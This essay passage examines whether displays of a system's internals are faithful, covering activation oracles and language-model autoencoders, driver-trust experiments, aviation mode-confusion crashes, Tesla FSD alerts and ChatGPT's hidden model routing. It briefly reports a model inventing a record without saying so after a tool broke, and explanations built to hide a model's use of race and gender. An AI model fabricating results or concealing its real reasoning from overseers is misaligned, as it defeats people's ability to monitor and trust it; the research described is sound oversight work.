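In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models, called oracles, to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle's prompt contains the activations in place of certain words, followed by a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?" The training set of about a million examples consisted of questions about the instructions given to a chatbot, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks of predicting the words before or after the point where the activations came from.

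They then tested the oracles on models trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracles named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. Because the word never appeared in the text, this is good evidence that oracles can extract information from activations. But a display that is wrong four times out of five is not much use to an operator, especially as the researchers acknowledge that the oracles often guess wrongly and did not train them to express uncertainty.

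Anthropic's natural language autoencoders describe a model's activations without being asked a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*) paired a network that turns activations into a short description with one that turns the description back into activations. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the original activations h and the rebuilt activations ĥ. After training, the pairs recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

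A description can lead to a good reconstruction and still be false. The formula doesn't require it to be readable either, so the researchers first trained both networks on summaries written by Claude and then penalised the describing network for drifting far from that style. The descriptions still include many false statements about the text. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred at several points in the text were more likely to be true.

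### Does the sentence describe the model or the translator's guess?

A translator is itself a language model, so it can answer sensibly from its own knowledge without learning anything from the activations. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) first tried questions from earlier evaluations of translators, such as which currency a country uses. Llama 3 answered 64 percent correctly both when it translated activations and when it read the question and the original text instead. Good scores on these questions are therefore no evidence that a translator reports what is in the other model.

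They then invented people and trained a target model on facts about them, such as their favourite food and country of origin. A trained translator that had never been shown these facts named the right country 72 percent of the time when the facts fitted stereotypes suggested by the people's names. Its accuracy fell to 3 percent when the researchers shuffled the facts so that the names gave no clue, and to zero when the names and facts were wholly invented.

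The result was even more damaging when the arrangement was reversed, so that the translator had learned the invented facts and the target model had not. A translator that reported only what the target had learned should have scored zero, but this one named the "correct" favourite food 45 percent of the time. Some of its answers may have been lucky guesses, but the target had no information about these people for it to report.

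These experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters and fairly narrowly trained translators. In a similar test with shuffled facts, the more broadly trained oracles of Karvonen and colleagues reached about 14 percent accuracy on open models and 35 percent on Claude Haiku 3.5. Broader training therefore helps, but the open models gave the right answer more than 80 percent of the time when asked directly.

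Another shortcut is to reconstruct the text from the activations and answer from the reconstruction. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that this makes oracles hard to evaluate, because an oracle that only reconstructs the text can score as well as one that reads the model's own conclusions. A dashboard that used a text-reconstructing oracle would show users their own input instead of the model's conclusions.

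### Testing whether a sentence explains an action

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some descriptions by editing them. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a carrot, the description of its activations suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the poem then ended on "mouse" or "house".

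Adding activations that contain the idea of a mouse might make any model more likely to write "mouse", but a second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, while hidden instructions said that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common than a random change to the activations did, although the edited text didn't mention any number. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues for a weaker reading, in which the added activations act like a new instruction in the prompt. On that reading, the experiment shows that this internal state can affect the model's choice, but not that the state was a belief about rewards, as the original description said.

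A broader test is whether the descriptions help someone predict what the model will do. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected unexpected behaviour from ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find its causes. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread what a short piece of code did in 26 of 30 attempts because two parameters had the misleading names "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error only once in 30 attempts.

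They then gave another AI model the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some versions of this predictor also had access to activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or a third method that breaks activations into labelled features. None of these tools improved its predictions. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6 percent of the edits that did change the behaviour.

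This test does not rule out other uses, because the predictor could already read the whole conversation, which often contained strong clues, and could not alter the activations. But the test closely resembles the situation of a chatbot user, who can also read the conversation and wants to know which part of it produced the answer.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found the same weakness with planted hints. They showed a small model 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answer marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. By removing this last hint, they could tell whether it had caused the model's mistake. They improved the autoencoder in several ways, including giving it activations from many layers. Its descriptions still became no better at revealing whether the hint had mattered, possibly because the activations contain little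 information about what the model would have done without it.

The descriptions were more promising as a warning that a model was making something up. In one set of tasks, a broken tool kept the model from looking up a record, and the model invented one without saying so. Some descriptions of its activations at that point included phrases such as "mock license records". Only about 1 percent of honest conversations set off a false alarm. However, the results varied too much between training runs for the researchers to compare versions of the autoencoder.

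Bazzani and Mossing also reduced false statements by rewarding accurate ones near the end of training. The judge could check claims about the text and what might come next, but did not reward or penalize claims about the model's inner state. A reader who saw that the checkable claims had become more accurate might therefore also trust the claims about the inner state more, although the new training did not directly correct those.

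### Early fuel gauges and the wrong tank

Chen and colleagues defend TalkTuner's imperfections by comparing it to the first fuel gauges in cars. Their needles swung wildly as the car moved, but drivers could still tell whether they had any fuel left. The researchers present TalkTuner as a prototype for learning what users want, and for that purpose the comparison is fair.

It is less convincing as a defence of a finished product, because it covers only one kind of error. Suppose a fuel gauge's readings scatter around the true level with a standard deviation of 10 litres. If the errors are independent, the average of 25 readings will have a standard deviation of 2 litres, since the standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of readings. But if the car has two tanks and the gauge is connected to the one that doesn't feed the engine, averaging will give a good estimate of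 the fuel in the wrong tank. If the driver always fills both, the gauge may look right for months before the engine runs out of fuel while the gauge reads half full.

Some of TalkTuner's errors were temporary, since its accuracy improved as conversations went on. But it improved little for women, so longer conversations would not necessarily have corrected the bars. How closely the bars are tied to the chatbot's answers is a separate question. The control probes show that the chatbot can act on these attributes, but the bars take their values from the reading probes, whose link to the answers is weaker.

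The danger of a wrong connection is greater for sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reasonably trust a claim more when it recurs, since random mistakes are unlikely to repeat. But a translator that fills gaps from its own knowledge may make the same guess every time. In the experiments with invented people, repeating the question would not have shown that the target model had no information about them.

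TalkTuner lets users pin an attribute and see how the answer changes, but pinning pushes the model hard towards a chosen group. A better test for a particular answer would remove the displayed attribute from the activations, as in *Amnesic Probing*, and have the chatbot answer again. If the direct flights to Hawaii reappeared, but did not when the software removed random directions instead, the user would have good evidence that the chatbot had left them out because of its guess about the user's income. This test would require several extra answers, so a dashboard might run it only when the user clicks a button beside a bar.

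## How people respond to displays of machine perception

An unfaithful display does harm when it leads someone to act wrongly, or to do nothing when they should act. Researchers who study this measure three things that are easy to confuse. Trust is how willing people are to rely on the system, and researchers usually measure it by asking for a rating. Situation awareness is how well people understand what is happening around them. Researchers measure it by pausing a simulation to ask questions, or by asking people to rate their own understanding. Intervention is whether people take over when they need to, and in time.

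A display can help drivers take over from the automation without increasing their trust in it. *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load* (Colley, Eder and colleagues, 2021) summarises two earlier driving experiments that showed people when the automation was uncertain. In Beller and colleagues' experiment, drivers had more time to spare when they took over, and they trusted the car more. In Helldin and colleagues' experiment, drivers took over sooner but trusted the car less. Measuring only trust would have led to opposite conclusions about the two displays, although both helped.

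People can also come to trust a system more without better understanding the situation. In *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019), researchers gave drivers either a little information about obstacles on the road or a fuller account. Both raised trust, but only the fuller account improved the drivers' situation awareness.

### Showing that the car is unsure

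In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues measured all three outcomes in one experiment. In a simulator, 34 drivers solved visual search puzzles on a tablet during a 20-minute automated motorway drive through changing fog. One group saw an animated heart on the instrument panel that beat 50 times a minute in clear air and 140 times in thick fog. At the end of the drive, in thick fog, the car approached a stopped vehicle. With 7 seconds left before impact, it signalled the driver to take over.

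| After the request to take over | With the heart | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision | 2.77 s | 1.64 s |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |
| Time until the driver's first input | 2.09 s | 2.36 s |

The drivers who were shown the heart kept a larger safety margin and swerved less sharply. The difference in reaction time could be due to chance, so they probably did better because they already knew what was around them. They had looked at the road more as the fog thickened, and they answered more questions correctly when the researchers froze the simulation. Their trust fell as visibility worsened, while the other group's trust stayed about the same in fog and clear air.

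Drivers with the heart display reported more effort and solved fewer puzzles than drivers without it, even in clear air. Before the takeover, they spent about 12 percent of their time looking at the display.

This is good evidence that a display can improve intervention, but the conditions were favourable. The car asked the drivers to take over, so the experiment shows how ready they were, but not whether they would have noticed a failure without that request. The researchers also tied the heartbeat directly to the fog and made the car fail when the fog was thickest. A real car might fail in clear weather, while its display shows low uncertainty. Drivers who saw a calm heartbeat at least didn't trust the car more than the other group did.

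### Colouring in what the car detects

Colley and colleagues tested a display closer to those in today's cars. They showed 41 people a video of a drive through the centre of Ulm, Germany, once as filmed and once with people, vehicles and signs coloured in by an image-recognition model. With the colouring, the average self-rating of situation awareness rose from 16.61 to 21.02. Trust hardly changed, from 3.31 to 3.32. Participants could not intervene in the drive.

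The researchers filmed the drive on a phone and added the colours afterwards, so the colours could not have affected the driving. Viewers still felt they understood the situation better. They may well have understood the street better, since a coloured pedestrian is easier to spot. But they could not learn from the colours what was controlling the car, and a general rating of situation awareness does not distinguish understanding the street from understanding what controls the car.

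Average trust may also have stayed the same because opposite reactions cancelled out. One participant said the colours showed how poor the recognition still was, and that they had trusted the car more without them. Others disliked the flicker, which the researchers had deliberately left in to show the model's uncertainty. Smoothing it out to please these viewers would remove the evidence that led the first participant to trust the car less.

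The style of a display may matter less for trust than having one at all. *How Should Automated Vehicles Communicate Critical Situations?* (Colley, Krauß and colleagues, 2021) compared four designs in virtual reality with 20 people. All four raised trust compared with no display and differed little from one another, although a sample this small could easily miss a moderate difference. People also seem to judge the car by its display. In *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations* (Colley, Rädler and colleagues, 2022), participants who disliked a visualisation also rated the car's abilities lower.

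### Displays that were wrong on purpose

Researchers have also deliberately given people false information about safe driving. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people short videos of simulated drives with spoken and written explanations. Each person saw nine situations in three versions with identical driving. In one version the explanation was correct, in another it described the car's action correctly but gave a wrong reason, and in the third both the action and the reason were wrong.

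Errors in the car's explanations made people less comfortable relying on it and more likely to want control, and bigger errors had bigger effects. People even rated the driving itself as worse. But participants saw each situation three times, which made a wrong explanation easier to spot than it would be on a single real journey.

Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) used longer drives of about four minutes in a virtual-reality simulator for *A transparency paradox?*. Their 39 passengers heard the car announce what it detected and why it was acting. On one drive the announcements were too vague to reveal any mistake, calling every car, motorbike and bicycle a "vehicle". On the other two drives they were specific, and 1 of 22 was wrong on one drive and 12 of 24 on the other. For example, the car called a pedestrian a cyclist, or said that a green traffic light was switched off. The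 passengers then rated their feelings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Announcements | Felt safe | Felt anxious | Felt like taking over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Specific, 12 of 24 wrong | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

Hiding the errors did not make passengers feel safer than hearing one small error did. When errors were frequent, passengers were clearly more anxious and wanted to take over more than on the vague drive, but the difference in wanting to take over between the two specific drives could be chance. The simulator did not let them take over, so the last column measures only how much they wanted to.

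The passengers' anxiety was reasonable, even though the errors had no effect on the driving. A car that labels pedestrians as cyclists is dangerous if it uses those labels to plan its path, and the passengers had no way of knowing that this car did not use them.

Ratings given after a drive don't show who noticed an error, or how soon. Omeiza and colleagues also gave passengers a button to press whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe, and the number of presses differed between the drives. But passengers could press it for any of the three feelings, so the presses don't reliably show who noticed an error either.

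In both experiments, people could catch the errors by looking at the road. Looking at the road would not help them if a display showed it correctly but was wrong about what controls the car. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, tested a similar case outside driving. They built a model that predicted whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit another crime, and made it use race and gender, which law students had told them such a model should ignore. They then wrote simplified explanations of the model, each matching its predictions in at least 97 percent of test cases. Each of 41 law students saw either the model's real rules or one of the explanations.

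Of those who saw the model's real rules, 9.1 percent would have trusted it enough to deploy it, compared with 88 percent of those who saw an explanation that cited previous jail terms and missed court dates instead of race and gender. Each version had only about ten readers, but the gap is too large to plausibly be due to chance. The researchers had warned everyone that the explanations showed only correlations.

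Lakkaraju and Bastani give a simple proof that such an explanation can match the model perfectly. Let x₁ be an acceptable feature and x₂ a forbidden one, and suppose that the two always have the same value:

model: output 1 if x₂ ≥ 0, otherwise 0

explanation: output 1 if x₁ ≥ 0, otherwise 0

The two agree on every case until someone changes x₂ alone, as with the visitor without a vest in the warehouse example. Of six other students who could question the model's behaviour interactively, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races, only one trusted it.

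### Explanations with nothing in them

People may find an explanation convincing even if it has no content. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) asked 30 people to use a diet app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and liked salad least. The app recommended salad for lunch. One group got no explanations, and another got real ones that mentioned calories, nutritional values and the app's certainty. A third group got empty explanations, such as that the recommendation was best "since it was calculated by the algorithm".

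| Out of 10 people in each group | No explanation | Empty | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Agreed that they felt they understood how it reached its results | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The empty explanations raised trust almost as much as the real ones and left at least as many people feeling that they understood the algorithm. The groups were too small for fine comparisons, and all the participants had a background in computing. The mother was willing to eat the salad if the alternatives would noticeably hurt her diet, so choosing it was not clearly a mistake.

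In other experiments, by contrast, poor explanations lowered people's trust in the AI. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people to judge whether a song had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none. In an image-classification task, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them.

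The difference may arise because people can compare an explanation with a picture or a song, but few can check a calorie calculation in their heads. If so, passengers should be fairly good at rejecting a false statement about the road and poor at rejecting an empty reason for braking. TalkTuner's users made a similar check when they judged the chatbot by whether its bars described them correctly.

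### Faithful displays that didn't help

A faithful display can also make people worse at catching mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model added up weighted features, such as $350,000 for each bathroom. Some participants saw only the predicted price. Others also saw the weights, and this display was faithful because the model used those weights to calculate the price.

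In the first experiment, people who saw a simple model with two features were better at guessing what it would predict. They also reported slightly more confidence in it than people given a hidden model with eight features, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. Everyone then saw an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected the price less than people who couldn't.

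The second experiment found the same result with lower prices, but the third did not. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, which probably made them look at each apartment first. The fourth experiment tested whether the weights had distracted people from the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without a warning, participants who saw the weights again corrected the model less than those who didn't. When a message pointed out the combination, the difference essentially disappeared.

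These participants were members of the public using one kind of model, and pilots or engineers might cope better with the extra detail. But the results show that understanding how a model works is different from noticing when it is wrong. People could see from the weights exactly how the model reached its price, but they still had to notice for themselves that the method did not suit this apartment.

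Tatasciore et al. (2024) found more favourable results in a study of people using automated decision support. Greater transparency helped people use the automation more accurately and make correct decisions faster, and it reduced the workload they felt. It also raised their trust, so trust and performance improved together in this case. Showing the automation's confidence had no overall benefit. When the displayed confidence was low, people rejected more of the bad advice but also accepted less of the good advice.

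The warning about the odd apartment and Kunze and colleagues' beating heart may have worked because both showed people when to look more carefully, and people could then see the problem for themselves, on the road or in the list of rooms. Neither gave much information about how the system reached its output.

### An object shown and then ignored

For a driver, an object missing from the screen is a different fault from an object the car ignores. Colley and colleagues assumed that viewers would take an uncoloured object as undetected, so they coloured every important one. Their first study, a simulation with 32 people, supports this assumption. Participants rated the car as worse at recognising stationary objects when the windscreen overlay coloured only moving ones, such as people and vehicles, than when it coloured signs as well. A driver who sees a stopped lorry through the windscreen but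 not on the screen therefore has a reason to suspect that the car has missed it, and to brake.

If the lorry is on the screen, the driver no longer has that reason. The driver knows that the car has detected it, has probably seen the car brake for many displayed vehicles, and may wait for it to brake again. Suppose the car is travelling at 25 metres per second when the driver notices the lorry 100 metres ahead. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 45 metres to stop. If the driver decides to brake at once and takes one second to react, the car has 75 metres left. If the driver waits two seconds before deciding, it has 25 metres left and hits the lorry at about 17 metres per second.

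None of these experiments tested whether drivers wait longer when the object is on the screen, so this remains an inference. The evidence for it is mixed. Kaufman and colleagues found that people judged the driving by the explanations, which suggests that they expect what a car displays to match how it drives. But the viewers in Ulm rated the car's recognition more highly when they saw the coloured objects, while their ratings of its steering and speed control did not change significantly. They may have judged the car's perception and its driving separately. However, a rating given after a calm video is weak evidence of what someone would do in the two seconds before a crash.

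*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes an experiment that researchers could adapt to test whether a display of what a car perceives affects when drivers brake. Drivers in a simulator supervised a partly automated car and were told to intervene if it behaved unsafely. On every automated drive, the car headed towards a collision with a motorcycle and gave no warning, as if it had failed to perceive it. Researchers could keep the car's path the same, add a screen that shows the motorcycle to half the drivers and omits it for the others, and compare when the two groups brake. They would need to put the failure after many uneventful drives, because drivers who expect a failure every time will not wait to see whether the car reacts.

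A third group could see the car's planned path as well as the motorcycle. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) cites an earlier study in which displaying the planned path raised trust. Here the display might usefully lower trust, because a line running straight through the motorcycle would show the driver that the car was not going to avoid it, provided the line was the path the car would actually follow.

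## Mode confusion in aircraft, cars and chatbots

A driver who sees an obstacle on the screen may wrongly expect the car to brake for it. Operators can make a similar mistake about an automated system's mode, the state that determines how it responds to a given input. Mode confusion occurs when the operator believes the system is in a different mode from the one it is in. According to Sarter's *Investigating Mode Errors on Automated Flight Decks*, reports of such errors in modern cockpits began in the late 1980s.

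### A missing decimal point at Strasbourg

On 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter was approaching Strasbourg in darkness and cloud. The captain had briefed a descent at an angle of 3.3 degrees, which at that speed means losing about 1,000 feet per minute. Instead, the autopilot took the plane down at 3,300 feet per minute. About 45 seconds later, the plane hit a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board.

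The pilots set the descent with one knob and one small display window. In flight path angle mode the number in the window meant degrees, and in vertical speed mode it meant hundreds of feet per minute. *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) gives the reading as "3.3", but the two modes looked slightly different. According to *Airbus A320-111*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, the window would have shown "-3.3" for the angle and "-33" for the vertical speed, with the name of the mode nearby.

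Investigators never proved that the crew had chosen the wrong mode. They thought it quite probable that the crew had either confused the modes or set the wrong number, and very improbable that the control panel had malfunctioned.

If the crew did choose the wrong mode, the "-33" in the window accurately showed the command the autopilot was following. The flight director, a pair of crossed bars on each pilot's main screen, was also accurate. Its bars are centred when the aircraft is doing what the autopilot has been told to do, and they were centred during the descent. The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) concluded that pilots would immediately read centred bars as "configuration correct". The bars compared the aircraft's path with the command, so they could not show that the command differed from what the pilots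 wanted.

In angle mode, the screen would have shown a small aircraft seen from behind instead of crossed bars. The commission thought this crew lacked the experience needed to link each symbol to its mode. The captain had 8,806 flying hours, but only 162 of them on the A320.

A later simulator experiment suggests that other crews could have missed the error. In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 2007), airline pilots flew approaches in flight path angle mode, and on one approach an experimenter secretly triggered vertical speed mode. Ten of the 12 pilots failed to detect the high descent rate before the aircraft was well off its intended path.

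European certification rules already required the cockpit to indicate the active mode, and the A320 did so. But the commission criticised the mode labels on all new aircraft of the period because they were small groups of letters and numbers that a pilot had to look at directly and decode. In its *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993), it asked for the window to show an unambiguous number and for the main flight display to show the target value too. The window now shows a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "-3300".

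A warning system that measures height above the ground can catch such an error whatever mode the autopilot is in. Air Inter had not fitted its A320s with a ground proximity warning system. In a computer simulation of the flight, the first useful alarm came 18 seconds before impact. Crews took about 6 seconds to react on average, and the autopilot needed another 7 to stop the descent. That would have left 5 seconds to spare.

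The commission declined to conclude that the alarm would have saved the aircraft. The model available when Air Inter made its decision gave false alarms on this approach, and the commission thought a crew used to them would very probably have ignored the real one. It thought the crew would probably have reacted if they had had better procedures and training. In two similar incidents, this kind of alarm alerted pilots that they were in the wrong descent mode.

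### How operators lose track of the mode

The psychologists Sarter and Woods (1993) studied airline pilots for NASA and titled one of their papers "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?" They regarded mode error as a joint failure of the pilot and the machine. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* explains that it requires both a user who loses track of the current mode and a system that interprets the same input differently in different modes. At Strasbourg, for example, dialling in 33 could produce either a normal approach or a very steep descent.

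Modern autopilots make this harder because they can change mode without a command from the pilot. One pilot in an Australian survey described flying an idle descent along a programmed route when air traffic control asked for a new heading. When the pilot entered it, the autopilot also switched its vertical control to vertical speed mode, which the pilot had not requested. Pilots have to notice such changes while doing other work. Sarter and Woods found that most difficulties arose in unusual, time-critical situations, such as an aborted take-off.

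A pilot can also select a target that the autopilot is not going to follow. Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl (2003), in *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods*, explain that some modes are first armed and become active only when a condition is met. For example, an autopilot might climb at a set speed with altitude capture armed, then level off as it nears the selected altitude. In one MD-88 incident, the captain adjusted the climb speed, which disarmed the capture without his knowledge, and the aircraft climbed past its selected altitude of 5,000 feet. A pilot may not notice such an error until later, because the aircraft behaves as expected until it should level off.

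Sarter and Woods recommended fewer and simpler modes, training in realistic situations, and better displays of the current mode and of what could change it. They also suggested using sound and touch, because pilots already have a lot to look at. But the Strasbourg commission thought that one such cue, thrust levers that move as the autopilot adjusts the engines, would have helped the captain very little. The A320's levers stay still, and the commission estimated that if they had moved, their position would have differed from that in a normal descent by only about a fifth of the range.

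### A controller with no label

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic controller, the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that did not appear on the mode display. MCAS adjusted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. It relied on one sensor at a time. On 29 October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines crash in March 2019, which also involved MCAS and a false sensor reading, killed 157.

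In its final report on the Lion Air crash, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found that the lack of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training had made it harder for crews to respond. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, and an alert should have appeared when they disagreed, but Boeing had not enabled it correctly.

The pilots could see and hear the trim wheels turning beside them, which showed that the tail was moving, but no display identified the controller moving it. The day before, a different crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft and survived by switching off the electric motor that moved the tail. Pilots could therefore stop the movement without knowing its cause, but they had to work out what to do while dealing with several other warnings.

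### False, ambiguous and silent displays

The display window at Strasbourg was accurate but ambiguous. A pilot who looked carefully and knew the two formats could have worked out the mode from it, so a clearer format was a sensible remedy.

A false display is more serious because reading it carefully doesn't help. A fault discovered in an A320 control panel in September 1992 could corrupt the selected value as it passed to the autopilot's computer. The commission thought the fault very unlikely to have caused the Strasbourg crash. But if a panel shows one number while the autopilot follows another, a pilot can discover the error only by checking a different instrument or noticing the aircraft behaving oddly.

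The display gave no indication of MCAS, so making the existing mode labels larger would not have helped the pilots. Pilots often take the absence of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong, and these pilots also had no reason to look for a controller they had never heard of.

### How often pilots choose the wrong mode

The best-known figures come from the Bureau of Air Safety Investigation's *Advanced Technology Aircraft Safety Survey Report* (1998). The Australian bureau distributed 5,023 forms through airlines in the Asia-Pacific region and received 1,268 replies. The percentages below exclude pilots of McDonnell Douglas aircraft and all second officers, because too few replied.

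| What pilots reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Had selected the wrong mode by accident on occasion | 73% |
| Thought that modes could change without adequate indication | 31% |
| Worried that the automation might be doing something they didn't know about | 21% |
| Still did not understand some modes | 15% |
| Did not always know which mode the automation was in | 11% |
| Thought there were too many modes | 9% |

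The 73 percent is the share of pilots who had ever made the mistake, not the share of flights on which it happened. Most presumably noticed and corrected it, since they remembered it. The 11 percent may be too low, because a pilot who is wrong about the mode usually feels sure of it. Only a quarter of the forms came back, and pilots who had experienced problems may have been more likely to reply.

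Pilots evidently wanted better information more than they wanted fewer modes. Of the 338 pilots who gave usable answers when the bureau asked for details of a particular difficulty, 44 percent described something that happened during descent. The bureau recommended that every mode change produce both a visual signal and a sound.

Avi-Go's *Automation Surprise* gives more recent but less detailed figures from a survey of 145 airline pilots, who each had about two mode confusion events a year on average. Automatic control of climb and descent along a programmed route caused the most trouble. If that average is typical, an airline with 3,000 pilots would have about 6,000 such events a year, nearly all of them harmless.

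General Aviation News (2026) reports an analysis of safety reports that pilots and others voluntarily send to NASA. The share related to automation rose from 8.6 percent in 2015 to 11.2 percent in 2024. This category is broader than mode confusion, and the share could have risen because more small aircraft now have advanced autopilots. The rise is therefore weak evidence that pilots are becoming more confused, but it suggests that three decades of research have not solved the problem.

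### When Tesla's cameras can't see well

Tesla's FSD software is either engaged or not, so it has at least one clear mode boundary. But it can stay engaged while glare, fog or dust impairs its cameras, and the driver then needs to know that it has become less capable. In mid-2021, when Tesla began dropping radar and relying on cameras alone, it added software to detect this degraded state and warn the driver.

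The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, is investigating whether that software works. It opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, after four crashes. In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), it described the possible defect as a failure "to react appropriately" to poor visibility. When it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002) on 18 March 2026, it described the problem as a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver, so the investigation is now largely about the information the car gives the driver about its own state.

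The upgraded investigation covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes it reviewed the software either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. NHTSA found further crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

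A late alert is of little use because drivers need time to respond. Drivers in Kunze and colleagues' fog experiment took more than two seconds, long enough for a car at 30 metres per second to travel 60 metres.

An alert can fail for two reasons, which need different repairs. If the software does not recognise that its cameras are impaired, the car has nothing to display, and Tesla has to improve the detection. If the software recognises the problem but warns too late or too weakly, Tesla has to change the alert. In its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla, for each crash, how many visibility alerts the car produced, how long before the crash the last one came, and whether each was visual, both visual and audible, or "Non-Driver Facing". The answers should help NHTSA tell the two causes apart.

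In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. In its letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA also asks why, and whether Tesla tested how the change affected drivers' ability to recognise that they needed to intervene. A quieter alert could be justified if the old one sounded so often that drivers learned to ignore it, as the commission feared pilots would with the ground proximity alarm. But a driver who relies on FSD may not be looking at the screen when a silent alert appears.

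Drivers' expectations also affect how they interpret the absence of an alert. NHTSA asks Tesla to explain public statements, including Musk's reply, "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", to a post claiming that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believes this will take the absence of an alert in fog to mean that the car can cope. According to the letter, drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening.

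NHTSA also asks Tesla to recreate what the car's screen would have shown before and during each crash, and to provide the car's planned path. If the planned path ran into a vehicle, investigators could then check whether the screen showed that vehicle.

The evidence so far justifies an investigation but does not show how common the fault is. Nine crashes are few among 3.2 million vehicles, but some of those vehicles may rarely use FSD. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, and it is examining six more incidents. Tesla began developing an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed.

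NHTSA gave Tesla until 12 August 2026 to reply. By early December 2026, the agency had announced neither a recall nor an end to the investigation. The upgrade to an engineering analysis matters because NHTSA must carry one out before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*).

### When another model answers

A chatbot can change mode by passing a message to a different model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it put several models behind one name. A component called a router chose whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model answered. On the first day the router failed for several hours, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this had made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent. Users saw the same name whichever model answered, so they couldn't tell a weak model from a routing fault.

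OpenAI made a more contentious change in September. Early that month, it announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model regardless of which model the user had chosen. Later that month, subscribers who had selected the older GPT-4o noticed that some replies had a different tone, and found that another model had written them even though the menu still showed GPT-4o.

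Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then said that OpenAI was testing a safety router for sensitive and emotional topics. The router worked message by message, any switch between models was temporary, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

Like the lamp at Three Mile Island, the menu showed the command rather than the result, so it gave the wrong model for some replies. OpenAI had announced the policy in advance, but users couldn't tell from a general announcement which replies came from another model.

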